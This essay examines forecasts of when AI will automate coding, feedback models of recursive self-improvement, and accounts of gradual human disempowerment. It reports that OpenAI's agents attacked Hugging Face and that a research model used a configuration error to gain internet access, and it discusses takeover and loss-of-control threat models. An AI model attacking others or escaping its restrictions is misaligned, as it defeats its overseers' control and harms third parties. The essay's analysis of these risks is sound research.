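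According to the essay, it is "perfectly reasonable" to build a model without such shocks, as long as forecasters clearly flag the omission and, if the chance of a shock is significant, estimate that chance. That seems a fair standard. A forecaster who knows a lot about computing and little about the Chinese military would probably make the model worse by building a war into it, but can quote a market's odds of war next to the result.

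The war would also be hard to add because it isn't independent of AI. Rapid progress in AI could make an attack more or less attractive to China. If American or Chinese leaders recognised AI's importance during a war, they might bomb data centres. Multiplying a single probability of war by a single delay leaves out these effects.

### What the trend already includes

A defender of trend forecasts might reply that disruptions are always happening and the trend has continued despite them. Between 2019 and 2025, AI companies faced a pandemic, a worldwide chip shortage and American restrictions on chip exports. If those events slowed progress, METR's doubling time of 207 days already reflects the slowdown, and a separate allowance for disruptions would count them twice.

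But there was no war over Taiwan in those years, so the trend doesn't account for one. The absence of a war also doesn't show that the danger is small. A shock with a 6% chance of happening each year has a 69% chance of not happening in six years.

Brendan Halstead, another of the AI Futures forecasters, considers a slower-acting example. AI systems that show poor judgement or pursue the wrong goal are less useful to programmers. This weakness has held AI back for as long as anyone has measured its usefulness, so the trend should already reflect it. But if technical skill improves faster than judgement, poor judgement could become the main bottleneck and slow progress more than it has in the past.

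METR's long-run trend also includes favourable surprises, such as the gains from reinforcement learning after 2024, which few people could have quantified in 2019. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that similar inventions will keep arriving at about the same rate, without having to name them. This relies on stationarity, as does a forecast of how many new drugs regulators will approve, but the fall in the trend's doubling time from about 200 days to 89 suggests that the rate was not constant.

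### Why the tail moves more than the median

Suppose that each year, if an automated coder hasn't already arrived, there is a 15% chance that it will. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is 0.85ᵗ, which falls to 50% after about 4.3 years (the median) and to 10% after about 14 years (the 90th percentile).

Now add a shock with a 6% chance each year, a little over half the yearly rate that Manifold's odds imply for an invasion. If it comes, it strikes at the start of a year and permanently reduces the chance of arrival to 5% a year. The chance of a year with neither a shock nor an arrival is 0.94 × 0.85, or 0.799. Adding up the cases with and without a shock gives:

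P(not arrived after t years) = 0.623 × 0.799ᵗ + 0.377 × 0.95ᵗ

| | Without the shock | With the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.3 years | 4.9 years |
| 90th percentile | 14 years | 26 years |
| Chance of arrival within 5 years | 56% | 51% |
| Chance of no arrival within 20 years | 4% | 14% |

The median moves by only about seven months because in most cases the automated coder arrives before any shock. The shock comes first in about 30% of cases, and these make up nearly all of the tail because they involve long waits. Even if the shock stopped AI development for good, the median would rise only to about 5.6 years. There would no longer be a 90th percentile, however, because the automated coder would never arrive in about 30% of cases.

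Leaving out this shock makes little difference to someone who only wants to know whether to prepare for automated AI research within five years. But an insurer, or a government considering a 20-year programme to retrain programmers, needs to account for it, because the model without the shock understates the chance of a long wait by a factor of more than three.

The effect on the tail depends on the damage being permanent. If the shock stopped all progress for two years and the chance of arrival then returned to 15%, it would delay arrival by at most two years, and the 90th percentile would rise from 14 years to at most 16. The two estimates of how long chip production would take to recover, 20 months and 15 years, therefore lead to very different tails.

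The example also assumes that the chance of arrival stays the same each year. In the AI Futures Model it rises and later falls, which makes the model's tail longer than the example's even without a shock. A member of the AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that the forecasters may become less certain if the milestone starts to look further away. Computing power and research staff grow more slowly in the later years of their projections, so the same amount of remaining progress takes longer.

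### Forecasts that assume nothing gets in the way

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project dealt with part of the Taiwan objection by changing what it claimed to forecast. Its dates now apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government intervention to slow it down. The group admitted that it had been unclear about this. Its supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it and some had assumed they did not.

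The group had moved from a muddled unconditional forecast to a conditional projection. Readers of the earlier forecasts could not tell whether Lifland's 2085 date included the chance of a war or a ban. The new condition is clearer, but it makes the headline dates earlier than they would be if the forecasters allowed for everything. The August update gives no probability that the condition will hold.

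The group also added two ways of estimating the date, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. The forecasters prefer the second, which in its simplest form needs three numbers. Kokotajlo, for example, thought AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, an improvement of 1 over their unaided speed. He expected the improvement to double every five months, and took an automated coder to mean a speed-up of 20 times, or an improvement of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

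The starting value is uncertain. Kokotajlo treated a speed-up of 1.04, from a METR experiment, as something like a lower bound. Starting from that improvement of 0.04, instead of 1, adds more than four and a half doublings and moves the forecast date to the first half of 2030.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. All three also leave out interruptions to the supply of chips, such as those a war could cause, so their agreement is not evidence about the likelihood or effects of a war.

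Forecasters still adjusted the model's dates for factors outside it, but by less. Kokotajlo no longer added a year and instead set his date one month earlier than the model's. Lifland still pushed his dates later, though by less than he had with the *AI 2027* model. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. That raised the chance of it arriving after January 2030 by a third, from 30% to 40%, but roughly doubled the chance of it arriving after January 2035. As in the worked example, allowing for unknown obstacles mattered most in the tail.

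### Checking a scenario against events

The group also tested its views by comparing *AI 2027* with what had happened since. Progress had run at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on the measure. If it continued at 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The scenario did worse on politics. It predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring computing power, which does not seem to have happened. The group's largest error was about how prominent AI would become in the public's mind, at least according to the survey it chose to measure this. Both errors were about how people would react to AI, while the technical predictions were roughly on track.

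This is only one scenario, and its authors graded it themselves, but it supports separating the technical forecast from guesses about how governments and the public will respond. It also shows that a written scenario can include predictions that a probability distribution over arrival dates leaves out, such as the Chinese government merging its AI projects, which did not happen.

### The pauses of 2026

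The new condition soon failed, though narrowly, when OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July, and there were early signs that OpenAI's next model might be dangerously good at hacking. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.

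In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted systems and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

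In November, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also introduced a trial 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model for research on improving later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

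The delay was at least six weeks, which is about a third of one doubling if the horizon doubles every four months. The actual loss is smaller because researchers can keep working while they wait to train the next model. A single delay of this length barely changes a forecast with a range of decades. Regular delays would matter more. If a company released a new generation every six months and progress stopped for six weeks each time, it would run at 77% of full speed, and five years of work would take six and a half.

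Competition also limits how much one company's pause can delay the automated coder. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one of them stopped for two years, a rival would overtake it within months, and the automated coder would arrive only a little later than it would have without the pause. A law that applied to all of them could delay it for as long as the law lasted. Forecasters who want to allow for slowdowns should therefore pay more attention to whether companies or governments act together than to the number of past pauses.

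### Slowdowns as reactions to progress

Companies and governments are more likely to hold AI back when it improves faster, so none of these pauses was random. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. His company's delay, like OpenAI's, was a reaction to the process that the forecasters were modelling.

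Leaving out such a reaction makes very early dates look too likely, whereas leaving out a lasting war makes the forecast's tail too short. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of an automated coder within two years, but governments would impose a two-year slowdown in half of the cases where progress is that fast and in none of the others. Including the slowdown lowers the chance of arrival within two years to 15%. The 90th percentile doesn't change if it was more than four years away, because the coder still arrives within four years in every delayed case.

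Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that people can change the chance of an AI disaster by what they do, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. He was writing about the risks, but the point also applies to dates. The people best able to change when AI arrives read these forecasts, and a forecast that it will arrive soon may persuade them to delay it.

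The AI Futures Project treats deliberate slowdowns as something to choose rather than predict. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as controlling when AI above a stated level of ability is developed in a country or worldwide. In August the group began to simulate the training of the leading AI system explicitly, partly to estimate what would happen if a policy reduced the available computing power.

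This is the right kind of model for a government deciding whether to slow AI down, because the government needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. A forecast that already included the government's decision would not help it decide. Someone choosing a career or buying shares in a chipmaker needs the unconditional date instead.

A forecaster can give a separate forecast for each of a few scenarios, along with a rough probability for each scenario. For example, the chance of an automated coder before 2030 might be 60% if nothing interferes, 30% if governments impose a slowdown and 20% if there is a war over Taiwan. If the scenarios themselves have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, the overall chance is 46.5%. A reader who thinks war is twice as likely, and an undisturbed world correspondingly less likely, can change those probabilities to 45%, 25% and 30% and get 40.5% without rebuilding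 the model.

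## Models of AI speeding up AI research

Another question is how fast AI would improve once an automated coder exists. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that it might not, because progress could slow even in a fully automated laboratory if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

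Models of AI speeding up AI research mostly produce claims about the threshold past which progress accelerates by itself. Such a claim can still be true if a war or a ban only delays the process, so the shocks that matter are those that do more than delay it.

### The feedback ratio

Let b be the feedback ratio. If the first doubling of research speed takes a time T and b stays the same, the second takes bT, the third b²T, and so on. Call the total S:

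S = T + bT + b²T + b³T + …

Multiplying both sides by b gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting that from the original leaves S − bS = T, so

S = T / (1 − b)

This holds only if b is below 1. At 1 or above, the terms don't shrink and the total grows without limit. The table shows the difference when the first doubling takes six months:

| b | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
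|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About a week | 19.4 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years | No limit |
| 1.2 | 31 months | 13 years | No limit |

Ten doublings make research about 1,000 times as fast. The sensible reading of the first row is that, with b below 1, research keeps accelerating without outside help until it reaches the limits of chips, electricity or the best achievable algorithms. The model leaves out these limits, so the row reaches infinite speed after 20 months, which is impossible.

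With b at 0.7, if a government halts all the research for a year and then lets it resume where it stopped, the total rises from 20 months to 32. The halt delays the date but does not change b, because each remaining doubling still takes 70% as long as the one before.

### Estimates on both sides of 1

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have published two estimates of b. One, about 0.7, comes from the April 2025 model behind *AI 2027*. They roughly calculated it from a guess at how long human researchers would need, without AI's help, to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best researchers.

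The AI Futures Model of December 2025 relies more on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. With Eli Lifland's median values, each doubling of software efficiency needs about 24% more research effort than the last, because the easy ideas are gone. The AI's taste also improves with each doubling, which makes each experiment about 19% more valuable. This doesn't fully offset the extra effort, so each doubling takes about 5% longer than the last. Taste doubles once for every four doublings of efficiency, over which the 5% compounds to about 20%, so the median b is about 1.2.

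The estimate of b is very uncertain. It was below 1 in 38% of the simulations, and at or below the *AI 2027* figure of about 0.7 in 17%. Most of the change from the earlier model came from a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves, which the forecasters based on how fast AI systems had passed through the range of human ability on other measures. Estimating this one quantity differently was enough to move the central estimate across the threshold, although no shock occurred between April and December.

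These values of b describe research taste alone, with coding ability and computing power held fixed. In the full model the supply of chips keeps growing, so AI can improve quickly for a while even if b is above 1. Better coding helps less and less, because researchers still need chips to run their experiments. Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance of doing so within three years. (Superintelligence here means an AI that is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all mental work.)

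Lifland then raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model left out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the rest of the economy. This adjustment was towards a faster outcome, whereas he had moved his arrival dates later to allow for unknown errors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who made similar adjustments, trusted this part of the model less than the part that produces dates.

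### An economic version of the threshold

Economists describe feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues apply a standard economic model of innovation to AI, in which better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps with the research. Adding the two effects gives

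total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on the pace of improvement)

With the number of researchers and chips fixed, progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, and 1% better algorithms make an AI 2% more capable. If each 1% of capability adds 0.2% to the pace of improvement, the total is 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9, and growth slows. If it adds 0.3%, the total is 1.1, and growth accelerates. The threshold is 1, as it is for b, but this version counts doublings of algorithmic efficiency. At a total of 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and at 1.1 it takes about 7% less time.

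To find out which side of the line AI is on, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. They also estimated that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each roughly tripled every year, so research effort had to double for each doubling of efficiency to keep up the pace. For AI to sustain the pace alone, each 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

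The observed increase seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point over those 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and they conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

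That conclusion depends heavily on which estimates are used. A METR survey of technical workers found speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold speed-up would be only about 4% per point. But in another estimate listed by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% observed. Research inputs may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

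An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the speed-up had gone from twofold to fourfold during the last four points, it would have grown by nearly 19% per point over those four, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably rising. They call their calculation "back-of-the-envelope" and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

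According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a closely related threshold, rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI research has crossed that threshold. Companies can produce rapid growth by buying more chips, and a feedback loop can be above the threshold but too slow for anyone to have noticed. The shorter doubling times in METR's recent measurements are therefore weak evidence about b.

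### Acceleration that stops

The elasticities can change as research proceeds, so being above the threshold today doesn't guarantee staying there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI training than others, which would produce temporary "growth spurts".

Suppose training has two necessary steps that each cost $50 million, and AI can help improve only the second. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to $50.5 million. Overall efficiency can never more than double, however much the second step improves. A researcher who measured progress during the first improvement might find strong acceleration and wrongly expect it to continue.

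Acceleration could also be limited to certain skills. An AI might improve quickly at tasks that computers can check, such as making a program run faster, and much more slowly at work where success is hard to measure. Research on algorithms could then speed up a lot while the rest of the economy barely changed.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss politics separately from the technical conditions for acceleration, which don't include events such as a war or a ban. They treat it as something that could stop acceleration even if the technical conditions were right. For example, developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. In a larger version of their model, more capable AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn make AI more capable. Political opposition could also affect this feedback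 loop, since restrictions on selling AI would weaken it.

### Adding the rest of the economy

A more complete economic model might seem to solve the problem of omissions. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is one of the most detailed attempts. It has three linked parts:

- Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, the software-adjusted measure that the AI Futures Model also uses.
- Effective compute determines what share of work tasks AI can do, and how cheaply.
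- Automation raises economic output, part of which pays for more AI.

This makes investment a result of the model instead of an assumption. Users can also make it costly to build chip factories quickly, cap the size of training runs to imitate regulation, or tax hardware. Someone who worries about a particular law can see its effect in the model with their other settings unchanged.

An optional part of the model represents investors who don't know how much computing power full automation will need. They start with several possible curves relating computing power to automation, some of which level off early, and discard those that don't fit what they observe. Doubt makes them invest more cautiously. But the true curve in the model always reaches full automation, so investors who fear that AI will stall are always wrong. All the surprises come from a list that the user wrote beforehand.

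*GATE* still leaves out a good deal. It does not include shortages of training data, so its automation dates could be too early. In the model, a single planner makes all the investment decisions for everyone's benefit, so no rival companies race each other or hold products back. People in the model never invent new kinds of jobs, and no law reserves work for human judges or lawyers.

Epoch AI's model does not let AI speed up research outside AI, which Epoch AI acknowledges may make the economic effects look too small. The modellers left this out partly because including it would often make growth head towards infinity in a finite time, and the method for finding the best investment plan has trouble with unlimited future consumption. Since some of the model's omissions make progress look too fast and others make its effects look too small, the results are neither an upper nor a lower bound.

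### A model with no disruptions

Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025), in *Large Language Models*, proposed a much simpler model of self-improvement. In their design, a language model writes its own tasks and code, scores its own answers and uses the scores to train its successor. As it improves, it can write more complex programs. The highest complexity its programs ever reach is c_max, and γ is the complexity of the complete program for training a new model. If c_max is greater than γ, the AI can build its successor from scratch. The paper does not estimate either value.

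One objection is that this loop might not work at all. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the inference that a language model gets better when retrained on its own output. Without some outside standard, the model may drift or lose variety. An AI that writes faster code and times it on a trusted test has such a standard. Ishizaki and Sugiyama's design lets the AI run its code, which could provide an outside standard, but the AI also does the scoring.

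They then ask how the number of AI systems, N, would grow if the systems kept producing others. One of their equations is

dN/dt = N(aN² − (k/L)N + r)

Here r is the growth rate when there are few systems, L is the number of systems the available resources could support without efficiency gains, k sets how strongly crowding slows growth, and a measures how much the systems gain from becoming more efficient and acquiring resources. If r equals k, growth never levels off when a is greater than k/(4L²).

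With k = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is 0.000025. If a is 0.00002, a population of ten systems grows to about 138 and levels off. If a is 0.00003, the bracket is always positive and growth keeps speeding up. The outcome depends on a small difference in a, which nobody has measured.

Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model assumes "no external disruptions or other limiting factors", following the philosopher David Chalmers. *Why do we need social singularity?* calls this an unrealistic simplification, since people develop technology within a society that can resist it. That criticism would clearly be right if the model were a forecast, but Ishizaki and Sugiyama mainly describe conditions under which self-improvement could take off, and a conditional claim can be true even if its conditions are unlikely.

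Their own equation shows where that defence fails. Suppose a war permanently destroys half the chips, so that L falls from 100 to 50. The threshold for a then rises from 0.000025 to 0.0001. Since a is still 0.00003, it is now below the threshold, and a population of AI systems that would have grown without limit levels off at about 54.

Whether growth ever levels off can also depend on when the war begins, even though a threshold claim is supposed to hold whatever the date. If the war began after the number of systems had passed about 612, growth would continue, because the gains from having more systems would outweigh the lost chips.

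### Which shocks change b

The one-year halt left b at 0.7. A permanent slowdown that affected every doubling equally would also leave b at 0.7. If fewer chips made each doubling take 50% longer, the first would take nine months instead of six, and the total would rise from 20 months to 30. Research would still accelerate, because each doubling would still take 0.7 times as long as the one before.

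A fixed wait has a different effect. A safety rule might add a month to every doubling, for example by requiring companies to test each new AI before using it for research. Ten doublings would then take about 29 months instead of 19. Research would still speed up at first, but no doubling could take less than a month, so b would rise towards 1 and the total time for all the doublings would no longer be finite.

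A lasting loss of chips may also change b, if researchers need more compute to benefit from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which an AI's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the smaller of that compute and the quality of its algorithms. With compute at 100, raising the quality of the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect. In this example, if the supply of chips stopped growing, progress would eventually stop too, however capable the AI researchers were.

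There is evidence that algorithms have helped most at large scale, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers looked for such algorithms, expecting to have more chips every year. If chips ran short, researchers might look for methods that work well on fewer. A model based on past discoveries would leave out that reaction and overstate the damage from a shortage.

The difference between delaying the doublings and changing b can be large. Suppose research starts with a six-month doubling and a b of 0.7, and a shock arrives after three doublings. If the shock halts work for a year, the tenth doubling ends about 31 months from the start. If it instead raises b to 1.2 without halting work, the tenth ends after about 59 months, and each later doubling takes longer than the one before.

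A new training method could have the opposite effect. In the AI Futures Model's median case, the AI's taste improves by 19% with each doubling of software efficiency. If an invention, even a modest one, raised that to 26%, b would fall from 1.2 to about 0.97, and research would begin to accelerate by itself.

How well a threshold claim withstands omissions thus depends partly on how far b is from the threshold of 1. Someone confident that b was 0.7 could ignore any shock that raised it by less than about 40%. Estimates of b now range from well below 1 to well above it, so nobody has grounds for that confidence, and a modest omission could reverse the conclusion.

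AI companies can measure the strength of the feedback repeatedly, which they can't do with the date of a war. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With those figures, analysts could recalculate the threshold after a loss of chips or a new training method, even if they hadn't predicted either.

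## Accounts of gradual loss of human control

Humans could also lose control to AI even if AI research never accelerates by itself. Two accounts describe how this might happen over years or decades, with no machine seizing power. In one, AI systems take over so much work that economies and governments stop needing people. In the other, AI causes a series of smaller harms that leave society too fragile to survive the next crisis. Both outcomes depend on whether people resist, so omitting their reactions from a risk model could be more serious than omitting a war.

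### Influence that depends on being needed

People influence companies and governments on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a product. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the influence people have because these institutions depend on them may matter more. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, even if it holds no elections. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

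These accounts begin with the economy. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Each company still has to keep up with its competitors, so managers who insist on checking every decision lose business to those who let AI decide. Some of the damage may come early, because people stop learning skills they expect AI to have soon. That leaves fewer capable people to hire, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

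Culture changes in a similar way. Ideas have always spread through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens if AI systems write, recommend and consume much of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

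Finally, governments could come to resemble those that can ignore their citizens because oil revenue funds them. They would tax AI companies instead of workers, and their automated police and soldiers would be less likely than human ones to refuse an order.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to stop. Companies can spend AI profits on lobbying against restrictions. If the government taxes those profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from one institution to another. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in anything important. In the worse one, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems use these resources more profitably.

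### Smaller harms that end in a collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligent AI causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can get into important networks through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

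In Kulveit and colleagues' account, ordinary competition is enough to cause a gradual loss of human control, without any shock. Kasirzadeh's account does require a shock as a trigger, but it doesn't have to be a cyberattack. Suppose a society can survive anything short of the kind of crisis that comes once a century. Over 20 years, it has about an 18% chance of meeting a crisis it can't survive. If accumulated damage leaves it vulnerable to crises that come once a decade, the chance rises to 88%. An analyst could leave out any single type of crisis without changing this pattern much. Leaving out repairs would matter more, because a society that recovers between crises stays near 18%.

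### How far either account is a model

Neither account is a formal risk model, since nobody can put numbers into it and calculate a result. Kulveit and colleagues make their case in words, apart from one graph of wages from a simplified economic model. In that model, the share of tasks that AI can't do falls to zero in a fixed time, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. Because that time is fixed in advance, the model rules out any reaction that would slow automation.

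Kasirzadeh uses diagrams from systems analysis, the study of how disturbances spread between connected parts. Her graph of growing disruption has no units of time, and she leaves simulations to future work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual loss of control as a flowchart that runs from capable AI, through widespread use and job losses, to people being unable to afford to live. A flowchart shows the order of events, but not how strongly each leads to the next or what might interrupt them.

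Kulveit and colleagues give no date or probability. They mostly write that humans "could" gradually lose control, though they add that disempowerment would be the likely result if institutions kept drifting away from what people want. Their claim is closer to a conditional projection than to a forecast.

### The missing resistance

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences nevertheless treats both accounts as forecasts and considers them unlikely. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he objects that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse. He expects people who lose their jobs or freedoms to organise, as English textile workers did in 1811 and 1812 when they smashed power looms.

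"Exclusively" is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, and they discuss laws, taxes, protests and revolution. But they expect all of these to weaken as AI takes over more work:

- A strike has less effect if the employer can use AI instead.
- A government with AI surveillance may be able to predict protests and break them up early.
- A company or country that holds back loses out to those that don't.
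- The more valuable the AI that a law forbids, the more people gain by evading the law.

They therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps.

Kasirzadeh also includes some resistance. The line on her graph zigzags to show temporary recoveries, and she mentions a threshold past which stabilising feedback can no longer contain the damage. When citizens resist surveillance, however, the government responds with more of it. In her 2040 scenario, companies block the taxes needed for a universal basic income, and the riots after the blackout deepen the crisis.

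Jedlička is right that resistance never succeeds in either story, but the authors did consider it. They disagree with him about whether resistance would last.

### A toy model of resistance

A small model shows why this disagreement matters. Let x be the share of society's tasks for which people rely on AI. Reliance spreads in proportion to how common it already is and how much is left to take over. Resistance removes a constant fraction c of it each year, as unions, lawmakers and consumers return some tasks to people:

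dx/dt = rx(1 − x) − cx

Reliance stops changing when r(1 − x) = c, which gives x = 1 − c/r. With r = 0.4, the results are:

| Resistance, c | Level at which reliance settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 25% |
| 0.4 or more | 0% |

Leaving a resistance of 0.1 out of a model makes the end state wrong, however long the forecast runs, but leaving out a two-year interruption only makes the date wrong by two years. Without resistance, reliance takes about 11 years to rise from 10% to 90%. If a government freezes it for two years along the way, the rise takes about 13 years, and reliance still approaches 100% afterwards.

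This supports Jedlička, but only because c stays constant. Suppose instead that resistance weakens as Kulveit and colleagues expect, in proportion to the share of tasks that people still do themselves. The constant c becomes c(1 − x), and the equation simplifies to

dx/dt = (r − c)x(1 − x)

With the same starting values, reliance now approaches 100%. The rise from 10% to 90% takes nearly 15 years instead of 11, so resistance now only adds another delay. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about how resistance weakens, leaving it out of the model changes when reliance approaches 100% but not whether it does.

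Resistance could also begin strong and fade faster, for example as 0.8(1 − x)², which falls with the square of the remaining human share. If people start to organise when reliance is at 40%, they take tasks back at a rate of 0.29 while AI gains them at 0.24, and reliance falls to zero. If they wait until it reaches 60%, the rates are 0.13 and 0.16, and reliance rises to 100%. The tipping point is 50%, so in this version even a brief shock can change the end state, for example by pushing reliance from 55% to 45%.

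*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, also argues for acting early, using the example of oil-rich states. It argues that governments that live on taxes from AI companies will have little reason to help citizens who have lost their jobs, so it urges governments to pass the law beforehand.

The toy model measures reliance on AI, not loss of control. People rely on pumps for nearly all their water and still have a say in how their cities are run. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic way of getting it back. A society could rely on AI for 75% of its tasks and still be able to overrule it, or could lose control at 30% if that share included the army and the courts.

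### Equations for parts of the process

Since 2025, researchers have published formal models of parts of the process, but these don't cover the economy, culture and the state together. They also handle reactions very differently.

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) measures people's economic power by their share of total labour income. In its model, human wages fall exponentially as AI does a larger fraction of the work. That fraction is an input, so someone who expects strikes or new laws has to estimate separately how much these events would reduce it.

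In *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), reactions enter as an added constant. The model has three linked equations, for human thinking ability, the quality of shared data and the capability of AI. The equation for thinking ability, H, is

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

Here u is how much of their thinking people hand over to AI, a is how fast they gain ability by thinking for themselves, b is how fast they lose it by not doing so, and r_H is outside help such as education. With a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and u fixed at 0.8, ability settles at 0.125 without help. An education programme that adds 0.04 a year triples it to 0.375. But the programme stays the same size however ability changes, so it represents a policy the modeller chose in advance and leaves out any response from a public that notices the decline.

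*The enrichment paradox* (2026) concerns whether people could recover. In its two equations, people delegate more when AI is more capable than they are, and they lose skills as they delegate. As long as AI remains below the maximum human ability, the model has two stable outcomes, and the starting point determines which one people reach. One is dependence, which the paper calls irreversible. It argues that once skill reaches zero, nobody can relearn it even if the AI disappears, because learning builds on existing skill.

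That conclusion depends on a small detail. The equation for human capability is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where D is the share of tasks that people delegate, and α and β set the speed of learning and forgetting. If ε is exactly zero, people with no skill (H = 0) never learn. If it is even slightly above zero, they do. With α = 0.1 a year and ε = 0.01, people who had stopped using AI altogether would get from zero to half of full capability in about 46 years. That would be too slow for most of those who had lost the skill, but it isn't irreversible.

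Reactions are part of the mechanism itself in Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, which models one person and an AI adviser. The person follows the advice a fraction ε of the time (this ε has nothing to do with the one above). After each round, this fraction changes to

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

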